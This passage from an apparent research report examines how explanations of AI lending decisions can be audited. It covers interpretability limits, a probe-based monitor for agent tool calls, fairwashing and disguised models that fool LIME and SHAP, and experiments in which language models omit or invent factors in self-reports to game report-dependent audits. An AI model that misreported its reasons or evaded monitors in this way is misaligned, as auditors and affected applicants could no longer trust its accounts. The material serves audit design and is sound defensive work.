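Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. A trained reader can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but tests on the real model take longer.

If those rates held for loan decisions, a reviewer who pulled 100 refusals would spend 100 to 200 hours reading graphs and get a usable account of about 25 of them. The yield would probably be lower, because a loan application is longer than an addition sum and graphs grow quickly with the length of the prompt. Someone would also have to train the substitute first, at considerable cost.

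A further weakness is that the substitute only approximates the original model. The best substitute for a small research model with 18 layers chose the same next word as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts picked to exclude the easy ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues instead report a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the small model. They add correction terms for each prompt to make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. Even when the outputs match, the mechanisms may differ. When the researchers interfered with both networks in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar in the layers after that.

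Because the method takes attention as given, it also cannot explain why the model picked out one part of the prompt over another. In the cosine problem, the graph shows what Claude did with the user's 4 but not why Claude used it. This is a serious gap for a lender, since the complaint about a postcode is that the model paid attention to it.

A graph that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method to look for problems and found none, this would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because they might well have missed the part that mattered.

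### What has changed since

The tools are now easier to get. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library for drawing these graphs, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A bank that rents a closed model from its provider can't use these tools on it.

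The main technical advance of 2026 is in reading what a model represents partway through its computation without drawing a whole graph. Anthropic's Jacobian lens does this by measuring how small changes at an intermediate layer affect later parts of the computation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding noisy measurements. In their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present this as an early result. A lens of this kind could show that the idea of youth was present while a model assessed Ms Novak's eight months in her job, but testing whether the model used that idea would still require an intervention.

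The leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions for the kind of complete account an auditor would most like. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team has made a similar move and now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

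One of Lindsey's reasons applies directly to written explanations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning therefore applies to fewer tasks than it did a year ago. The need for checks on models' internals is growing faster than the reliability of those checks.

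### A method from Barclays

Banks have shown some interest in this kind of research. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, applied it to financial tasks. They argued that it could help firms meet regulators' demands for interpretability, but conceded that it was "not yet widely adopted". Their second paper with the same main title (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps and can call outside tools, for example to fetch market data or place a trade.

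Just before each step, the monitor reads the model's internal state and breaks it into features. It passes these to two simple classifiers, called probes. The tool-need probe predicts whether the step requires a tool, and the risk probe predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The firm could then allow the step, send it for review or block it.

On a public dataset from Nvidia, the tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of steps for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Always giving the more common answer would have scored just over 50%. The probe works best for detecting missed tool calls. In a replay, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 343 steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 258 of them.

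The risk probe's 90.3% for GPT-OSS is less informative, though it sounds better, because about 89% of the calls were low risk. A monitor that labeled every call "low" would have scored almost as well. A more useful figure is that the probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

Tatsat and Shater chose to read features because a reviewer can see which ones set off a warning, although probes on the raw internal state were more accurate on this dataset. The benefit looks modest so far. Some of the risk features have sensible labels, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", but the leading tool-need features have labels like "mathematical expressions, numbers", which would not tell a reviewer much about a particular step. When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten most important features, the tool-need verdict for GPT-OSS changed in four of ten cases. They acknowledge that this shows what the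 probe relies on, not what causes the model to act.

The monitor also does not check explanations. A firm could adapt it to flag steps where the agent writes that it didn't need to look anything up but the probe indicates that it needed a tool. But when the probe signalled that GPT-OSS needed a tool, it was wrong 23% of the time, so a single contradiction would justify only a closer look. The tests used downloadable models and public data, not a bank's own systems, and Mannix (2026) calls this a research setup in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. There is no sign yet that any regulated firm checks its models' explanations this way in live use.

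### Which claims it could support

An auditor could reasonably accept this kind of evidence today against a specific claim about a specific output, such as "I carried the 1" or "I calculated the cosine." The graph suggests another mechanism, and interfering with the real model confirms it. The auditor should give the most weight to the confirmation, because it does not depend on the substitute being a good copy.

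Examining a model's internal computation cannot establish the reverse claim, that the model did not use an applicant's postcode or religion. To test that claim, running the model on matched applications that differ only in that detail still takes less work and gives more convincing evidence.

Internal evidence would be most useful on questions that such testing leaves open, such as whether the model treated Ms Novak's eight months in the job as a sign of unsteady income or of youth. In principle, someone could trace whether the features for job length feed features for age, then suppress the age features in the real model. If the link exists and the refusal turns into an approval, that would be strong evidence that even her second letter is false, which the file could not provide.

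With a closed model, only the provider could run this test, and it has a stake in the result. If it may try many prompts and submit the graphs it likes, the auditor is in the same position as the applicant whose letter a clerk picked from sixteen drafts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels before measuring the effects of interfering with the features. An auditor should require the provider to work in the same order, choose the cases, and ask for the unreadable graphs too.

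## Fair-looking explanations of unfair models

The problem of picking the explanation that looks best is older than chatbots. Banks and courts have long used models that score people from a table of facts, such as income, debts or past convictions. These models don't produce written explanations, so an organisation that has to explain one uses a separate program. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups showed how easily an organisation can use such a program to make an unfair model look fair.

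*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave a name to the practice of creating the false impression that a model respects an ethical value such as equal treatment. In the paper's scenario, customers suspect a company of discrimination and demand an explanation. The company keeps its model secret and offers a short list of if-then rules that supposedly summarises it. Many such lists imitate a complicated model about equally well, so the company can search for one that treats people more equally than the model does.

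A list of rules that explains a model can be measured by its fidelity and its unfairness. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give the same decision. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, so a model that approves 60% of men and 47% of women has an unfairness of 0.13.

That was also the gap between men and women in the first model Aïvodji and colleagues tried, which used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 0.058. A tool that ranks inputs by influence placed sex second for the model and last for the rules. On criminal records from Florida, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rules, but the rules agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, which is low enough that an auditor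 should reject them.

Producing a fair-looking explanation is even easier for a single decision, because the rules only have to match one verdict. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable verdict from the census model. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same verdict and showed no unfairness among similar people.

Rules meant to explain a model can match nine in ten of its verdicts yet show less than half of its unfairness. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 235 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. The rules copy every verdict, except that they approve 36 of the women the model refused. The gap shrinks to 5.8 points, but the rules still agree with the model on 96.4% of people. An auditor who checks only overall agreement will be satisfied and miss that all 36 disagreements concern women, which a count by sex would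 show.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that rules fitted to one group of complainants can still fit other people, or the company's model after an update, so an auditor can't rely on either check to expose them. In four datasets, they looked for explanations with less than half the model's unfairness. These agreed with the model on more than 92% of people in the census data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 81% in the Florida records and 90% in Taiwanese credit card data. The credit card result means little, since those models had gaps of at most 4 points to begin with. Agreement was about as high for people the explanations had not been fitted to. One explanation that matched a neural network on 95% of people also matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

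As a better check, they suggest building many explanations with the same high agreement with the model and measuring how much their unfairness varies. If the fairest explanation is far fairer than the model, a company could easily have picked it, so a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair. The explanations' unfairness varied more for the census data than for the Florida records.

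### Harmless reasons from LIME and SHAP

A company can slant its own summary of how its model makes decisions. LIME and SHAP, which are standard programs for explaining a model's decisions, look safer because an auditor can run them without the company's help. Some lenders use SHAP to pick the reasons in their refusal letters. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised models that decided only on race or gender, then counted how often the programs stopped ranking the true factor first.

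| Data | Only factor the model used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities, rated for violent crime | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For the loan applicants, the false reason was the size of the loan payments relative to income, which any loan officer would accept. The deception worked because both programs test a model on altered copies of real records. Many of those copies resemble no real person, so a model can treat them differently from the way it treats people.

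The disguise did not always work, especially against SHAP. When Slack and colleagues used two harmless factors instead of one to hide a model's reliance on race, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of the defendants. The models built to fool SHAP also matched the originals in only 75% to 91% of real decisions, so a company would have had to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest. The models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

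A SHAP or LIME report that leaves out race is poor evidence that the model ignores race if the company had something to hide. A report that names race deserves much more weight, because no company would bother to fake one. A model that decides only on race fails the counterfactual test immediately if the test applications look like real ones.

The attack is now seven years old and still works on the ordinary versions of SHAP and LIME. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated it to test a new check called AXE, which always scored the true explanation above the false ones. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a new explanation method as invulnerable to the attack, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. The tests in the first two papers used models built to fool SHAP or LIME. Since a model built to fool LIME already failed to fool SHAP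 in 2019, it isn't surprising that neither kind fools a third method. A harder test would use a model built to fool the new method itself. Attacks are also developing, and *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes another way to manipulate both SHAP and measures of fairness.

### Whether people believe them

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the effect on 47 law students who knew something about bail. The students first voted on which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The facts they most wanted it to use were past jail terms and missed court dates, and the ones they most wanted it to leave out were race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates.

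In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
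| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each explanation agreed with the model on more than 97% of defendants, so differences in accuracy cannot account for the result. The groups had only about ten people each, and 9.1% is presumably one person in eleven, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The instructions warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently did not help much.

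An explanation can accurately predict a model's decisions without mentioning race, even if the model uses it, because other facts can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that, in the extreme case, an explanation can match a model perfectly while omitting the factor the model uses. If everyone in one postcode belonged to one ethnic group and nobody elsewhere did, the rules "refuse this postcode" and "refuse this group" would give the same decision on every real application. To tell the rules apart, an auditor would have to invent an applicant who breaks the pattern. But a model built to hide its bias can treat unusual applicants differently, so the auditor has to keep the invented cases as ordinary as possible.

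### One explanation or two

Unlike these auditors, Ms Novak has only one refusal and one letter, and Le Merrer and Trédan prove that these cannot expose a lie. The bank may use some facts on her application but not others, such as her age. Every possible rule based only on the permitted facts either refuses her or approves her, and every such rule has an exact opposite, so half of them refuse her. An honest bank could have been using any of the rules in that half. If the real reason was her age, the bank can give one of those rules as its reason instead, such as "refuse anyone with less than a year in the job".

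Comparing her with a second applicant can expose the lie. Suppose the bank approves Mr Horak, who is 20 years older but matches her on income, debts, time in the job (eight months) and every other permitted fact. No rule based only on permitted facts can refuse her and approve him. Le Merrer and Trédan also proved that if a model's decisions depend on a forbidden fact, at least one such pair must exist.

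Such a pair is hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data, then replaced an applicant's age, employment, foreign-worker status, and sex and marital status with those of another real applicant. The verdict changed in 4.25% of cases on average. At that rate, an auditor needs about 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding an inconsistent one. When they changed only sex and marital status, which are a single entry in the data, the rate fell to 0.27%, which implies about 1,700 pairs. They give higher figures, 160 and 2,555. An auditor with access to the model can run that many tests quickly, but Ms Novak cannot, and a provider can block anyone who sends too many queries.

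In practice, a model can use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity without producing any inconsistent pairs, as long as postcode counts as a permitted fact. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same application, which language models do not do.

### Slanted explanations without cheating

The companies in these experiments deceive people deliberately. Bordt and colleagues argue that a company doesn't need to, because a complicated model leaves it so many defensible choices:

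- **The program.** SHAP and its rivals can disagree, as the first section showed.
- **The settings.** LIME's result, for example, depends on how far from the applicant it looks.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- **The comparison group.** SHAP explains a person's score by comparing it with other people's. If a bank compares a refused woman only with other women, her sex cannot explain the difference.

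Explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if..." are just as flexible. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant from outside that group that twice the income would have been enough. That may well be true, but the bank has left out that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

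Bordt and colleagues don't object to these programs when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. In that case, each of a hundred explanations is a clue. The researchers consider an explanation pointless or even harmful when the bank chooses which one to send to someone who might sue, because it makes an arbitrary choice look objective.

This argument goes slightly too far. A statement such as "with debt payments of 600 euros we would have approved you" is useful to Ms Novak whatever the bank's motives, as long as someone can hold the bank to it when she applies again. The argument is much stronger against using explanations to show that a model does not discriminate, because an auditor would need to know what the bank chose to leave out.

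Their fallback is to require simple models that people can read directly, though they knew of no research on whether such models still work when the two sides' interests conflict.

### Access to the model and fixed settings

Access to a model helps a good deal in spotting unfairness. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more of their students explore the bail model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of each race, and only one of the six trusted it. An auditor who can query the model can also test its decisions directly.

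But auditors have to be sure they are testing the right model on the right people. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness measures depend on the sample, and that a company can supply one that looks fair and still resembles its real customers. It calls the result an arms race between companies and auditors. As a precaution, auditors can draw the sample themselves from the bank's full records. They can also rerun old applications to see whether the model reproduces the decisions customers actually received. If it doesn't, the bank may have handed over a different model.

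A regulator could also prescribe the program, its settings and the comparison group. This would remove three of the four choices that Bordt and colleagues list, but the bank could still choose the model. Standard settings would not protect against a disguised model. Slack and colleagues varied several settings of LIME and SHAP after building their models, and the disguise still worked. Announcing the program in advance may make things worse, because the bank then knows which program its model has to pass. It would be safer for the bank to hand over its model before the auditor chooses the program.

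### What a cryptographic proof covers

Banks often refuse access because their models are trade secrets. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a way round this that relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the bank publishes a short code that fixes its model without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without showing them the secret numbers that went into it. For Ms Novak, the procedure would go as follows:

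1. The bank commits to its model before any applications arrive. It also commits to LIME's settings or makes them public.
2. She sends her application with a random number. The bank combines this with a secret number it fixed earlier, and the result determines which altered copies of her application LIME will use. Neither side can steer the choice.
3. The bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.
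4. Her computer checks the proof.

With standard LIME and small neural networks, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. A more careful version of LIME, which first looks for the nearest applicant with the opposite verdict, took nearly 5 minutes. These times are reasonable for a loan decision, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units each.

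The proof prevents the bank from using one model to decide and another to explain, changing the model for difficult customers, or rerunning LIME until it gets an explanation it likes. An honest bank could also use the proof to show that it had done none of these things.

Proving that an explanation was computed correctly does not establish that it is true. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model to discriminate while producing harmless explanations, and that their system would not prevent this. For example, a bank could commit to one of the disguised models of Slack and colleagues and use it for every customer. If the model refused a woman because of her gender, LIME, correctly run, would give a harmless reason, and the bank could attach a valid proof. She might then trust the false reason more than she would have without the proof.

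Yadav and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a further proof of how the bank trained the model. Such proofs are becoming available for models that banks use. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost, a popular method for scoring applicants. A proof of this kind shows that the bank followed a declared training procedure on declared data, but not that the procedure or the data was fair, so someone would still have to inspect both. None of these proofs can show that the bank acted on the model's output, since a loan officer may have overruled it.

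A proof of this kind would have a narrower use for letters that language models write, because the letter might still give the wrong reason. The proof could show that the declared model wrote the letter from the declared instructions, and a jointly chosen random number could stop a clerk from generating sixteen drafts and sending the best.

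## When the auditor can check only some of the stated reasons

The most reliable check on a stated reason is still to change that part of the application and run the model again. But trying ten replacement values for each of 20 entries takes 200 runs per file, so an auditor with limited access to the model has to choose which entries to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural choice, testing only the entries listed as important in the explanation, rewards explanations that leave things out.

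### The verification game

Zhang and colleagues treat the audit as a game. The auditor announces the rules, and the model then writes whichever report it expects to score best:

1. The model makes a decision, such as refusing a loan.
2. It gives every factor in the application a weight from 0 (no influence on the decision) to 1 (decisive).
3. The auditor picks some of the factors. For each one, it substitutes other values and records the share of these tests that change the decision.
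4. For each factor the auditor picked, the model loses the square of the gap between its weight and the recorded share. The other factors cost it nothing.

A factor's true influence is the share of replacement values that would change the decision, as measured over an unlimited number of tests. If half of the replacements for Ms Novak's eight months in the job would turn her refusal into an approval, that entry's influence is 0.5. The figure depends on the range of values the auditor draws from. Values between six and ten months might never change the decision, while values of several years might always change it.

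With only three tests, the auditor will record 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and never exactly 0.5. Even a perfectly truthful weight therefore loses some points on average:

expected loss on a checked factor = (weight − true influence)² + true influence × (1 − true influence) ÷ number of tests

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second is a penalty for noise, which is 0.083 for an influence of 0.5 and three tests. If the auditor chooses its targets without looking at the report, the model can reduce only the first term, which it brings to zero by reporting truthfully. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

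A truthful report is no longer the model's best choice once the auditor looks at the reported weights before choosing which factors to check. Suppose the auditor checks each factor with a probability proportional to its weight. The model still can't change the noise penalty on a factor, but it can now avoid the penalty by reporting a weight of zero, because the auditor never checks a factor with zero weight.

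### Two factors and one check

Suppose an application has two factors, time in the job and postcode, each with a true influence of 0.5. The auditor can check only one of them, with three tests.

A truthful report gives both factors a weight of 0.5, so the auditor is equally likely to check either one, and the model loses 0.083 on average whichever is checked. A silent report gives both factors a weight of zero, so under proportional checking the auditor checks neither and the model loses nothing. If the auditor instead picks one of the two at random without reading the report, a silent model loses 0.25 for the false weight plus 0.083 for noise.

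| Report | Expected score, checks proportional to the weights | Expected score, checks ignore the report |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (0.5 and 0.5) | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Silence (0 and 0) | 0 | −0.333 |

This example assumes that an auditor who receives a report full of zeros checks nothing. Zhang and colleagues openly adopt this generous convention because it shows the incentive most clearly. A real auditor would be unlikely to accept an explanation that contains no reasons.

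The problem survives without the convention, though in a milder form. Suppose time in the job has an influence of 1, so every replacement changes the decision, and postcode still has an influence of 0.5. A truthful report gives them weights of 1 and 0.5, so the auditor checks postcode a third of the time and the expected score is −0.028. A report that hides postcode and names only time in the job scores higher, at 0, because the auditor checks only time in the job and always confirms it. If the auditor had ignored the report when choosing what to check, this report would have scored −0.167 and the truthful one −0.042.

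Rewarding completeness with a bonus for every factor that the report names and the auditor checks leads the model to invent reasons. Suppose the bonus is 0.25 and the applicant's number of children has no influence on the decision. If the model reports a weight of 0.3 for it, a check brings a penalty of 0.09 and a bonus of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.16. Leaving the factor out would gain nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any bonus of this kind, some false weight on an irrelevant factor scores higher than a weight of zero.

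### Reserving some of the checks

In a report-independent check, the auditor chooses what to check without regard to the explanation's content. If all checks are report-independent and every factor has some chance of being checked, a truthful report is again the single best one. Zhang and colleagues also propose a mixture with the same total number of checks, in which the auditor makes a share of them report-independent and uses the weights to choose targets for the rest.

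A reserve of 10%, which they suggest is enough in practice, is too small in the example with two factors of influence 0.5. Telling the truth loses 0.083 there whatever the mixture, while staying silent loses 0.333 whenever a reserved check takes place. With a 10% reserve, silence loses only 0.033 on average, so it is the better choice. Telling the truth is better only if the reserve exceeds 0.083 ÷ 0.333, or 25%. With ten tests per factor instead of three, the noise penalty falls to 0.025 and the necessary reserve to about 9%.

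When all the factors have the same influence, the formula in the paper reduces to:

minimum reserve = (1 − influence) ÷ (1 − influence + number of tests × influence)

| True influence of each factor | Minimum reserve, three tests | Minimum reserve, ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 47% |

The last row should worry an auditor because a factor that changes the decision in only one replacement out of ten is easy to hide. A weight of zero is nearly right for such a factor, and the noise is large compared with its effect. Discrimination can easily look like this. For example, the religion effect described in the first section altered only a small share of Claude's loan decisions.

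Even when the truth does better than total silence, another report might do better still, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues say their theorem leaves open. In the example where time in the job is decisive, a reserve of 20% makes it unprofitable to leave out the postcode, but the best weight to report for it is then about 0.45 instead of the true 0.5, a gap an auditor can accept.

Checks that follow the report are still useful, even if the reserve of report-independent checks has to be so large. Ms Novak's first letter gave her debts as the reason, although they had no influence, and testing that reason would expose the error straight away. An auditor needs to look for false reasons like this one as well as omitted reasons, which report-independent checks find.

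### A simulated agent and five language models

Zhang and colleagues first tried the rules on a simulated agent, a program that calculates the best-scoring report. They gave it the influences they had measured in 4,000 answers from real language models.

| Checking rule | Factors left out | Factors inflated | Factors with the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the weights | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
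| Proportional, with a bonus for completeness | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Report-independent | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Under proportional checking, the agent gave 63.1% of factors their true weight, the same percentage it inflated once there was a bonus. The correctly weighted factors are apparently the ones that had no influence, for which zero is correct. If so, the agent left out every factor that mattered, and the result is worse than "36.9% suppressed" suggests.

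With a reserve of 10%, about 98% of the weights were true. This is better than expected from the table of minimum reserves, presumably because most factors in these data either always changed the answer or never did, which leaves little noise. Two other proper scoring rules gave the same 98% on a smaller sample, so the benefit of the reserve does not depend on squaring the gap. But the simulation mostly confirms the algebra and can't show how a language model behaves.

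This experiment used five models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, with 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: school arithmetic, questions about several paragraphs of text, yes-or-no questions that need common sense, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. The models answered each question and weighted its factors under an ordinary prompt, with nothing at stake. The score here is 1 minus the average squared gap, so a perfect score is 1.

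The average scores were 0.965 for arithmetic, 0.783 for the paragraphs, 0.709 for BBQ and 0.458 for common sense. A model that wrote 0.5 for every factor would always score at least 0.75, because no gap could exceed 0.5. On BBQ and common sense, the models' accounts of themselves were therefore worse on average than an answer that needs no self-knowledge. An auditor has to deal with this inaccuracy even if no one plays the game strategically.

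Some of the apparent errors may come from the tests. In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the mathematics in a job interview and John does well, and the model has to say who is good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and gave gender a weight of zero, but changing the gender changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues count this as concealment. But their edits to BBQ questions swapped attributes between the two people. If Helen became the one who did well, an unbiased model should change its answer too. In another case, a model replied that the text did not contain the answer, and the reply changed when any one of ten paragraphs was altered. The comparison required an exact match, so the same reply in different words would have counted as a change.

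In the main experiment on incentives, each model chose from a menu of reports that included the truth, silence and exaggeration. When the menu showed the expected reward beside each option, the models almost always chose silence under proportional checking and truth under report-independent checking. But they only had to follow the prompt's instruction to pick the highest number shown. When the prompt included the checking rule but not the rewards, the models adapted to the rule much less, even though they were told that factors with a weight of zero would almost never be checked.

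The models also played repeated rounds in which they saw their running score. Under proportional checking, they left out more of the factors that mattered. The effect was clearer for the two strongest models over 20 rounds, which suggests that better models may learn to omit these factors on their own. Zhang and colleagues treat these rounds only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

### The firm as the strategic party

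A model that writes letters for a bank usually knows nothing about the audit and gains nothing from passing it. The bank does know and gain, so it can keep whichever instruction has the best audit record. Suppose one instruction leads the model to name both time in the job and postcode, with their true weights, and a second leads it to name only time in the job. If the auditor uses the stated weights to choose what to check, the second instruction has a spotless record and the first a slightly worse one. A manager who compares only the records will keep the second, even though it hides the postcode. Under report-independent checks, the same manager would keep the first.

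This seems a more realistic danger than a model working out that it should stay silent, and it makes the weak results of the menu experiment less reassuring. Selection can produce the advantageous report even if no model understands the rules.

Two other recent papers also treat the organisation as the player. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer (a platform, a model provider or an in-house team) that responds to an audit plan the auditor has already committed to. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes a company with unlimited computing power and an auditor with a limited number of checks, and derives a minimum amount of unfairness that the company can always preserve after the audit. More checks and a stricter tolerance reduce this amount but do not eliminate it. The result concerns a model's decisions, not its explanations, but an auditor of explanations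 faces the same difficulty if the bank can change its model after the audit.

A firm can also influence the audit before it starts if it decides how to divide the application into a list of factors, because the auditor can't check a factor that isn't on the list. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors of the BBQ questions into two broad groups, the models' average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794 although their answers were the same. A bank that put "postcode and length of residence" under one heading could report the heading truthfully without revealing which of the two mattered. The auditor should therefore draw up the list and choose the replacement values.

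The bank could also remove much of the problem by testing every factor itself, since 200 runs of its own model are unlikely to cost much compared with a loan. A regulator could reasonably ask why a bank that can afford to do this submits an explanation backed by only a few checks. Limited checking is a more serious problem for an outside auditor, or when the input is a thick medical file rather than a form.

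### Lessons from costly verification

Economists have studied similar problems since Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), which analysed contracts where one person knows a fact that others can learn only by paying to check it. For example, when a borrower says that business was bad, the lender can pay to inspect the accounts but would prefer not to every time.

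A well-known result seems to contradict the warning about following the report. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers problems such as a dean's choice of which department gets a job slot. Each department knows how much the slot would achieve there, but the dean can find out only through a costly check. The dean's best procedure is to choose a default department and a threshold, then subtract the cost of checking from each department's claim. If no other department's result exceeds the threshold, the default department gets the slot without a check. Otherwise, the dean checks the department with the highest result, which gets the slot only if its claim proves true.

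The department that claims the most gets checked, yet departments still do best by being honest. If an exaggerated claim ranks highest, it is checked and fails, whereas a modest claim would only have lost the slot. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that checks reveal the exact truth, so an honest department has nothing to fear from one. Their procedure still works if being checked burdens an honest department, as long as the burden is smaller than the value of the slot.

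In the game about explanations, by contrast, a check can only reduce the score. This suggests awarding the bonus only when a test confirms that the factor mattered, which Zhang and colleagues did not try. Such a bonus would no longer reward invented reasons, but it would not stop explanations from leaving out real ones. If it were 0.25 in the example where time in the job is decisive, each check on that factor would earn 0.25, and each check on the postcode only about 0.135 after noise. The highest-scoring report would still leave out the postcode, because a check on it would earn less than a check on time in the job. Departments competing for the slot cannot withdraw one another's claims, but a single author writes all the weights in an explanation and can drop whichever would do worst under a check.

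The other difference is noise, and economic theory is less helpful here. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their procedure remains nearly optimal when checks are almost exact, but say that intermediate levels of noise are more complex. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026), students report their own competence and an examiner verifies only some of them. The paper finds the best possible procedure for perfect verification, but only good procedures for noisy verification, and these also use proper scoring rules. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) still lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem. An auditor who uses three tests per factor faces this problem.

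### Making the reserved checks count

Penalties for false reports matter as well as scores. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition for deterring an AI agent that would gain from having an improper action approved. If a false report costs no more to write than a true one, the condition is:

probability of detection × (gain + penalty) ≥ gain

Under a purely proportional rule, the auditor never checks a factor that the report leaves out. The probability of detecting the omission is zero, so no penalty, however large, can deter it.

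A small reserve changes this when the bank omits the same entry from many files. Suppose an application has 20 entries and the auditor makes two checks per file, with 10% of all checks reserved and spread evenly across the entries. Each file then has a 1% chance of a reserved check on the postcode. If the postcode's influence is 0.5, three tests have a seven in eight chance of showing at least one changed decision, so the chance of detection is just under 0.9% per file. To deter an omission in one file alone, the penalty would have to be about 113 times the gain. But a bank that omits the postcode from its letters in 500 such files has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once. The reserve therefore deters best if one discovery leads the regulator to reopen all the similar files.

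Spreading the reserved checks evenly is also wasteful when the auditor knows what the firm might want to hide. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who sees only a simple summary of a lender's complicated model and restricts the lender's choice on that basis. The paper tests this with a scoring model built from credit records, with more than 500 inputs. Without any restriction, the lender's approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. A general-purpose summary of the inputs that best described the model's average behaviour reduced the gap to 0.9 points. A summary of the inputs most closely related to differences between the groups reduced it almost to zero.

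The lesson from these summaries also applies to self-explanations, because a check aimed at a known conflict of interest does not depend on the report either. Zhang and colleagues likewise allow the auditor to weight its reserve towards factors that are critical for safety or that models have under-reported before. A lending auditor would give postcode a high weight. It should still choose some checks at random, since a firm that knows the targets can move its bias to a factor nobody suspects.

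Financial auditing has used a similar mixture for years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, reviews a selection of their completed audits. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, it picks most of them because it thinks they carry a higher risk of serious errors, and picks the rest at random to remain unpredictable. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* keep both methods. The firm under inspection has no say in the selection, and even the risk-based choices rest on the PCAOB's own assessment.

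An auditor also has to make the reserved checks it promised. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes the familiar problem that an expensive check may no longer seem worth the money once the report has arrived. If the threat works and the reports are honest, random checks will find little, and a manager looking for savings will want to cut them. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because it is extremely hard to tell whether someone is following a random plan. If the auditor drew the files and factors in public after the bank had submitted its explanations, outsiders could see which checks it had to make.

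## Reasons for refusing credit: United States lending rules

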